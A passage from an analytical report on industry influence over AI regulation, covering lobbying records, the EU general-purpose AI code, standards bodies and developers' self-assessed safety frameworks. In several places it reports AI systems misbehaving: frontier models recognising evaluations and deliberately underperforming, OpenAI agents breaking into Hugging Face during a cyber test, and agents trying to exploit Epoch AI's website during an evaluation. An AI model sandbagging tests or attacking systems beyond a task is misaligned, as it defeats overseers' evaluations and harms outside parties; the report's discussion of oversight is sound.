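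Critics disagree about the remedy. The 2024 study recommends that governments exclude companies from their delegations or include far fewer. Boatwright and colleagues had funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which also supports research on the harms of processed food. Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017) proposed a more modest change, listing business associations separately from public interest groups. In 2024 Codex still classed both as non-governmental organisations, so readers of its participant lists have to find out elsewhere who funds each one.

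## Interviews, press and lobbying records on AI developers

Food companies have attended Codex meetings for decades, so researchers can compare attendance counts taken thirty years apart. The record on AI companies is much shorter because governments began writing rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only around 2023. Most researchers since then have studied who talks to the rule-makers, and have rarely been able to show that a rule changed because a company asked.

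### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines American policy when the United States had almost no binding rules for general-purpose AI models. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, four of them European or British. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees named most often.

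| Channel | Meaning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Releasing or withholding facts selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they look up to | 7 |
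| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

Wei showed interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most, so the number who chose each channel partly reflects what was on the list. An expert who chose agenda-setting had not necessarily seen it change a rule. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

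Most interviewees also feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Critics of the large developers often say the opposite, that these companies want strict licensing to keep out smaller rivals, as in Stigler's theory. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to affect competition. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested a milder version, in which large companies ask the government to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

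The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes count as capture. The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about early in 2024, before Congress or the federal agencies had made rules that anyone could compare with the companies' requests.

### Coding the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

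- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
- market influence, such as setting standards through a consortium
- evasion of the law
- influence over research and public debate

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters articles with certain words in their titles, chose 181 relevant ones by hand and sampled from those.

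Two people coded each article separately and copied the passage that supported each label. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. For example, one coder had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government. The team dropped the label and limited that category to explicit threats. Because the coders agreed so little at first, another team using the same list could easily reach a different total.

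How the team chose the articles also mattered a great deal.

| Found in | Articles the researchers had shared (25) | Reuters sample (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| No capture | 0% | 15% |

The Reuters column is a better guide to ordinary coverage because people who study corporate power picked the other articles. Even so, the list includes conduct that is not capture in the usual sense. A company that ignores a privacy law breaks a rule rather than influencing one, although influence may lead to weak enforcement.

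News reports can show that a meeting took place, that a former minister joined an AI company, or that an official repeated an industry argument. They seldom reveal what happened in private, and successful lobbying may never reach the press. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how much capture occurs or link its mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their public summary nevertheless refers to the industry's "control of narrative and regulation", which the coding does not show.

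### Lobbying disclosures and public comments

Official disclosures are more reliable evidence of access. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Some of these lobbyists probably already worked for the same clients and added AI to the subjects they covered. In Brussels, senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 with industry.

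Specialist AI developers have increased their lobbying spending from a low base. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but American filings do not divide spending by subject, so nobody can tell how much of this concerned AI. The totals also omit advertising, research grants and most state lobbying.

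Public comments can be used to test the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did, which suggests that firms leave some of the formal argument to them.

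Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. Their evidence is limited, because the business group included firms of every kind, and a company that described its own unpublished tests without a citation would appear to offer no evidence. They also did not examine whether the agencies changed their plans. An agency's reply to comments is a poor guide to that, because in an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

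Consultations on AI can also draw a more balanced response than those on finance, where Pagliari and Young found that businesses sent most of the letters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 responses to its draft, with universities, industry and non-governmental organisations each supplying at least a quarter. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a smaller qualitative study, examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that participants shared. One would expect shared assumptions after successful agenda-setting, but senators may have held them before any company testified.

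### Who wrote the European code of practice

The best documented case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on the developers of these models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added the duties late and left them fairly vague. The code was meant to fill in the details. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the act, and those that do not sign must show this another way.

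The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than companies, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The experts, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on their first draft and 336 on their second.

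Developers met the experts in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). That was three weeks before the experts published their first draft, so developers had the kind of early access that Lall considers decisive.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process using interviews with participants and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that about 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and did not receive the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, but could not speak freely. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

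Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about headcount, since developers made up fewer than one in ten of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved. The Disruptive Competition Project, run by a technology trade association, also wanted developers to be better represented and asked for more time between drafts. Campaigners also wanted more time, but a large company can assign a whole team to a draft, while many non-profits had one or two people.

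The consultants the Commission hired to organise the process, Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, also raised concern. Wavestone had a contract to promote Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies, and CEPS counted several of the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consultants could have influenced the text when they summarised submissions for the drafters, but there is no evidence that they did. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

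### Testing one change in the code

The code became weaker in several places between its second and third drafts. The second draft would have required developers to check datasets from other companies for copyright problems, but the third asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The drafters also dropped numerical performance indicators and said they had tightened the reporting duties instead.

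The clearest change concerned large-scale illegal discrimination, such as when a model used in hiring or lending treats one ethnic group worse. The first draft named six systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers of the most capable models would have had to assess all of them.

| Text | Status of large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
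| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the drafters added a weaker list of risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the weaker list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every such developer must assess |

The change meets the first two parts of Commain's test for influence, because the rule moved and did so in the direction Google and Microsoft wanted. Both companies had sent EU governments confidential papers asking for discrimination to become an optional risk. The papers used identical wording, so the companies had either coordinated or copied a common source, such as a trade association's paper.

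It is much harder to show that the lobbying caused the change. The drafters said that feedback had led to "substantial changes" but did not say whose, and they received more than 300 other submissions on the same draft. They also had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and even a simple recruitment program can discriminate. American pressure is another possible cause. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI rules in February 2025, before the third draft, but the US government's letter against the code became public only in late April, too late to explain the change.

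Voluntary signing also created a practical reason to please developers, since a code that no large company signed would have looked like a failure. Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that companies used the threat of not signing to dilute the code. They added that the threat was weaker than it looked, because the Commission could make the code generally valid without any signatures. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Oueslati worked for a non-profit that took part in European AI policy debates.

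The change therefore counts as a lobbying success and possibly as influence. Minutes of the developers' workshops, or the drafters' notes on why they moved the item, could settle whether it was influence. Whether the public lost is also disputed. European lawmakers who had worked on the act wrote that the early drafts were "narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). These lawmakers knew what they had intended, but because they had to compromise on the law, they may also read it more broadly than its words allow. Under the final code, developers should still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but much of the judgment is left to them.

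Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive while others accused the AI Office of favouring American companies. Both descriptions fit the facts, since far more people could comment than in the Basel Committee's closed talks of the late 1990s, but the companies had better access to the drafters.

### The committees that write AI standards

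Technical standards for AI come from separate bodies in which companies take a direct part. The worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC share an AI committee, SC 42. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC share another, JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the AI Act. The formal members of both committees are national standards bodies, which send experts, many of whom work for companies.

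In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted on the European committee came from companies or consultancies. Industry had a smaller share on Codex's nutrition committee, but the two counts are not strictly comparable because consultants may work for clients outside the AI industry. The figure is evidence only of access. Nobody has matched the members' requests to changes in the drafts, most of which are not public.

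The standards matter because once the Commission has approved a European standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can refuse a weak standard, but it then has to wait for a better one or write its own specifications. One of Wei's European interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately stalling the standards bodies. No other interviewee mentioned this, and technical committees are often slow even when nobody is stalling them. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed in late 2025 to postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement, to December 2027 and August 2028, had become law.

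### Rules the companies opposed and rules they supported

AI developers have also lost some lobbying fights. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* concluded in November 2023 that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. But the act that negotiators agreed on the following month contained such requirements. The campaigners later described them as severely watered down, which may be right, but their earlier conclusion shows the risk of declaring capture before negotiations end. In July 2025 companies asked the Commission to delay enforcement and it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Companies seeking a delay had more success with the high-risk rules.

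California's record is similarly mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take safety precautions and allowed the state to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, over the objections of trade associations, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so the earlier opposition may have had a lasting effect even though the industry failed to stop the second bill.

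The developers disagreed about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, had supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European code, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped set up a fund for candidates who favour light regulation, while in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Young's work on Basel II suggests that divisions like these should weaken the industry's influence.

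Developers have also asked for binding rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Such requests suggest that companies do not always resist regulation, but they do not show that the companies want strict rules. A national law may replace tougher state laws, and a developer that already does what a rule requires gives up little by supporting it. Wei and colleagues also noted reports that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

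OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that rely on private checks on AI systems. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits by people their models harmed. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Outside checks burden developers, but protection from lawsuits benefits them, so support for SB 813 could reflect either public spirit or self-interest. Telling which would require knowing who pays and appoints the certifiers, and how much protection a certificate gives.

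The White House accord of September 2026 asks for less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, which resembles the preference for voluntary pledges that Birhane and colleagues found in some of the articles they studied. But Trump had already publicly rejected binding guardrails, so the companies may have had no need to argue for a weak agreement. Commain's test cannot separate influence from luck without an earlier, stricter draft for comparison, and the public record contains none.

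## Which mechanisms would recur with frontier AI developers

Firms gained influence over rules for banks, medicines and food through mechanisms that each depended on some condition, such as a drafting group that needed companies' data or a government that wanted to protect its largest bank. If governments agree on international rules for frontier AI, each mechanism is likely to recur where its condition holds for AI developers. No international body yet sets binding rules for these developers, so the evidence comes from how they behave under national rules and their own policies.

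### Developers as judges of their own risk

Internal models weakened bank capital rules because the bank that gained from a low risk estimate also produced it, and supervisors found it hard to check. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The largest developers have safety frameworks, which are internal policies that name dangerous capabilities and set the precautions each one requires. These frameworks vary widely in scope and consistency, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*.

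The table compares a corporate loan under Basel II's foundation version with an AI model under its developer's framework.

| Step | Bank loan | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Basel Committee | Developer |
| Estimating the risk | Bank, for the chance of default | Developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Turning the estimate into a requirement | Formula written by supervisors | Developer |
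| Approving the method | National supervisor | Developer |
| Checking the result | Supervisor and auditor | Developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

Developers therefore have more control than banks ever had. California limits this a little by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, and the European code does so by naming some risks that signatories must assess. Companies still mostly decide how much risk is acceptable.

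OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders oversees the policy and recommends safeguards. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI can release a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

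On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and would slow its development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the need for stronger safeguards to Astra and to a July incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

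The two-day gap looks worse than it was, because OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening Astra's protections. Following its framework also slowed OpenAI's work, since it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. A company that only wanted a lenient assessment would have avoided the Critical rating.

Most of the published evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of writing exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI also tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 attempts would get past the model's own refusals,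 and other filters would have to catch them. No regulator has set a limit on how many may get through. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing, but it made the final decision itself.

A bank gains almost nothing by looking risky, but a developer can gain from a high capability rating, because customers and investors also see it as a sign that the product is powerful. OpenAI's Critical rating is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a bank raising its own risk weights would be. The company has no similar incentive to find its safeguards insufficient, and it can sell the model only if it finds them sufficient.

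Unlike loans, AI models can also distort their own tests. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which frontier models recognised an evaluation and deliberately underperformed. Even an honest developer could therefore underestimate the danger.

Researchers can check a bank's estimates against later defaults, as Behn and colleagues did in Germany, but rare disasters leave no such record. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the estimate were right and 90% likely if it were wrong, so those ten years would provide almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right.

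### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Anthropic has published more than most developers about a different danger, that AI could automate AI research and speed it up beyond human control. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests.

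The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, which covers both 1% and 49%. A heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. After that, 15 chose the lowest answer and one never answered directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

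METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's survey might have produced much the same result if the conclusion had been wrong.

METR also objected to the threshold, which asked whether AI could fully automate research, because AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction. In November METR published a second study, based on three months of work inside Anthropic. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up, although AI could not yet do the most important research alone. The study covered newer models, so it does not contradict the February conclusion, but it suggests that METR was right about the threshold.

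A dispute in April concerned the formula for converting productivity gains into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity about ten times more than it had observed with its model Claude Mythos Preview before overall progress doubled. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, took this to mean speeding up researchers' work about 40 times and guessed that five times would be enough. For bank loans, supervisors wrote the formula that turned an estimate into a requirement, but here the company wrote it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic also credited the model's gains to human research on the basis of its own interviews, without sharing details.

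In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude was rated as "leading" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of the task and a person supervises.

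Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its staff. According to Globaia, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. This suggests that large errors are rare. But the 26% depends on the line between "leads" and the level below it, "collaborates", so errors of one level can change it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

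No rule yet depends on the index. If regulators based required safeguards on it, developers would have the same reason as weak banks to skew their ratings in their own favor.

### What outside evaluators change

Outsiders cannot measure most of this without the companies' help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases".

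The bank data suggest that outside checks help, since reported risk fell less in countries with stricter external audits. METR's reviews have also changed some results. Because of its first review, METR expected Anthropic to correct a statement that no survey participant thought the threshold had been met. METR's November estimate of the speed-up was higher than the figure Anthropic had published, mainly because METR could include newer, unreleased models.

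METR works by agreement with the developers it reviews. It accepts no payment for its reviews, but developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first review but did not, and the review came out months after the model was released. For the November study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

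Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September, while METR was still working on that study, Anthropic repeated a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. Access alone would not be enough. Weak banks understated their risks even though supervisors could inspect their models and refuse to approve them.

Outside testing also carries dangers. In November, Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another group's safety evaluation. Developers therefore have a real security reason to limit outside testing, but outsiders cannot easily tell when developers are using it as an excuse.

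### Early access and seats in the room

Banks gained from early access to the Basel Committee because supervisors needed their knowledge before writing the first draft, and opponents heard about the plans too late. The need for knowledge is greater in AI, since only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do. In May 2026 Anthropic briefed the Financial Stability Board on Claude Mythos Preview. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) starts from this briefing and compares how Spain, the EU and the United States manage AI risks to banks. The board had good reason to listen, and the briefing is evidence only that Anthropic had access.

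Opponents of capture are better prepared than they were in the late 1990s. Hundreds of organisations commented on the European code during its drafting, and some opponents work inside the companies. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter a statement by about 1,337 employees of the main Western developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dissenting employees could give regulators the expertise that Mattli and Woods say opponents need. But some signatories were founders and chief scientists, so the statement is partly a request from the companies' leaders.

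Drug companies got a founding seat at the ICH because they created it with regulators, mainly to avoid duplicate tests. Governments have not yet created an equivalent body for AI, so they can still decide whether companies will be members. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the obvious candidate for a seat. The ICH's history suggests that an AI body's purpose will matter as much as its voting rules. If governments set it up to spare developers from repeating safety tests, its members will probably spend their time deciding which tests to drop.

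Food companies filled places in Codex delegations partly because governments lacked their own experts. Governments' expertise in AI varies by country. Mehta notes that the British and American testing institutes and the EU's AI Office employ machine-learning specialists, so those delegations need not borrow staff from developers. Most countries have no such institute, and few have a frontier developer to borrow from, so their delegates would depend on what the companies and the larger governments told them. Industry is already strongly represented on technical standards committees.

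### National champions and equal terms

A regulator was most likely to defend its national champion at the Basel Committee when a rule would hurt that firm more than its foreign rivals. A strict AI rule would have very unequal effects across countries, because the United States and China host most frontier developers. Governments also want the models for defence and intelligence, so they may protect a developer even if it has not asked for protection.

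In the leaked Basel positions, no regulator opposed a proposal that its champion accepted. American politics in 2026 does not fully fit this pattern. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown in September, President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. When a country's leading firms disagree, its government can side with the ones it already agrees with.

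A close security relationship can also harm the firms. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to monitor developers' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that fall out of favour. This problem is distinct from capture, and giving regulators more power to resist companies could make it worse.

European leaders won the 2008 accounting change by arguing that American banks already had an advantage. Any firm with a rival that may face looser rules can make the same argument, and every AI developer has such a rival. According to Mehta, Anthropic's earlier scaling policy, its safety framework, included commitments to pause or halt, which its February 2026 rewrite replaced with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic explained this retreat by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",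 as quoted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

Thomas overstates the case in writing that competition left Anthropic "no choice", since OpenAI unilaterally delayed parts of Astra's development that summer. But a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended promise to stop.

Companies can also use the argument for equal terms to ask for stricter rules on everyone. In June Anthropic asked for a verifiable way to pause development worldwide and was wary of pausing alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Compliance is harder to verify in AI than in banking, where supervisors can inspect a balance sheet. Until governments can detect secret training runs, a developer can justify looser safeguards by pointing to what it suspects its rivals are doing.

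### Dilution after an agreement

Banks benefited from national adoption because each government could weaken or delay the Basel text, and each delay gave other governments a reason to wait. An AI agreement that countries had to write into national law could be weakened or delayed in the same way. The EU has already postponed its own rules for high-risk AI systems. The United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI and, as Mehta describes, redirected its federal testing institute towards standards and innovation in 2025. Neither government was adopting an international text, but both changed course quickly.

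Few countries host frontier AI developers, so fewer national laws would matter than in banking. Mehta thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would achieve a lot. But this concentration also makes a single refusal more damaging. If either the United States or China stayed out, a treaty would leave much of the most advanced development uncovered, and people anywhere can use the resulting models.

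### Borrowing from Basel

Some people see Basel as a model despite this record. Fortune (2024) reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, said in January 2024 that world leaders should work together on AI. Retail Banker International reported that he offered financial regulation as a blueprint. The timing was awkward, because American banks were campaigning against the last part of Basel III and the EU had not yet applied it.

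Mehta's proposal is more detailed. It would adapt six parts of Basel III, including tougher requirements for the most important firms and requirements that tighten when progress speeds up. It also covers models that developers use internally, which laws on product releases mostly miss. One of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by two ratings between 0 and 1, for its autonomy and its reach. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy rating of 0.8 and a reach rating of 0.5 would score 40. If the developer rated its autonomy at 0.4 instead, the score would halve. In the earlier loan example, a bank that halved its default estimate cut its required capital by only a quarter.

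Mehta expects developers to game these numbers and suggests an equivalent of the output floor. Any trained evaluator would rate a model from standard tables, and the developer would publish that result next to its own. This would address the gaming directly, but it requires a trusted standard method. The Basel Committee had a crude one from 1988, long before it let banks use models for credit risk. AI regulators would have to agree on theirs first, and Mehta wants developers to help set the thresholds.

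Mehta takes most seriously the objection that a Basel-like system could provide false assurance. A bank's capital can be checked against its accounts, and markets constantly reprice its risk, but neither check exists for a developer. A central bank also could not contain the damage from a developer's failure by lending. The regulator could end up with precise-looking ratios based on guesses. Mehta answers that pilot exercises would test the measures before anyone relied on them.

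AI also changes too fast for a process like Basel's. The Basel Committee took three years to agree on the output floor, whereas OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical seven months later. Rules that took years to negotiate would refer to models no longer in use, and regulators who tried to update the rules faster would depend even more on what developers told them.

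### Developers policing one another

Thomas wants developers to write binding rules for each other under government supervision. His model is FINRA, an industry-funded body that regulates more than 3,000 American securities firms under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves. Congress would require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write the rules. Each company would have a board seat alongside independent directors, and a new agency would have the final say. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose customers by taking more care.

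Thomas accepts that companies might capture the body, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would be easier to monitor. He adds that about a dozen members would be easier to supervise than thousands, and that compliance costs would hardly deter new rivals because a model already costs billions to build.

The small number of AI companies also makes collusion easier. Thomas mentions the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which Nasdaq dealers kept their margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes. The scandal led the regulator to demand more outsiders on governing boards. A dozen AI companies could collude more easily than hundreds of dealers.

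The procedure for minor changes carries most of the risk of capture. Under Thomas's plan, new testing benchmarks and adjustments to evaluation methods could take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend them later. Bank lobbyists won some of their most valuable concessions on similar details, such as the risk weight of a highly rated bond. A developer that could not get a test dropped might still get it made easier through this procedure.

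Frontier AI developers have a reason to prevent accidents that the public would quickly trace to them, because a disaster would hurt them too, just as poisoning customers hurts a food company. This is an argument for self-regulation, but a bank's failure also hurts its shareholders, and weakly capitalised banks still understated their risks. Thomas himself doubts that fear of lawsuits is enough, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

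Public attention may restrain AI developers more than it restrained banks in the 1990s. Thomas reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But public anger after the financial crisis did not stop banks from winning concessions on technical details in closed committees, and few voters will follow a dispute over which benchmark an AI standard should use.

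### Binding states or regulating firms

None of the four standard setters regulates firms directly, so their history gives only indirect evidence about an international AI body that would. The Basel Committee and Codex formally deal with governments, and firms reached them through bank supervisors, trade ministries and national delegations, mostly out of public view. The ICH openly gave companies seats. The steps that need their agreement are public, but they still let companies shape the text before regulators adopt it.

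A body with its own inspectors would avoid two of Basel's weaknesses. It would not have to trust national supervisors whose firms compete with one another, and national legislatures could not rewrite its tests. But it would deal constantly with the same few companies and depend on them for access, and probably for some of its staff. Governments would still control its budget and appointments, so a developer's home government could pressure it, as the EU did with the accounting board. Governments might also refuse to admit foreign inspectors to laboratories that work on military projects.

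Governments would probably agree more easily on a body that bound only states. Companies would then try to influence it through Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and other countries would see only the positions that those governments brought to the talks. Mehta's proposed safeguards against capture include disclosing officials' private meetings with companies and making officials wait before taking jobs at the developers. With a states-only body, these rules would have to apply in each national ministry as well as in the international secretariat.
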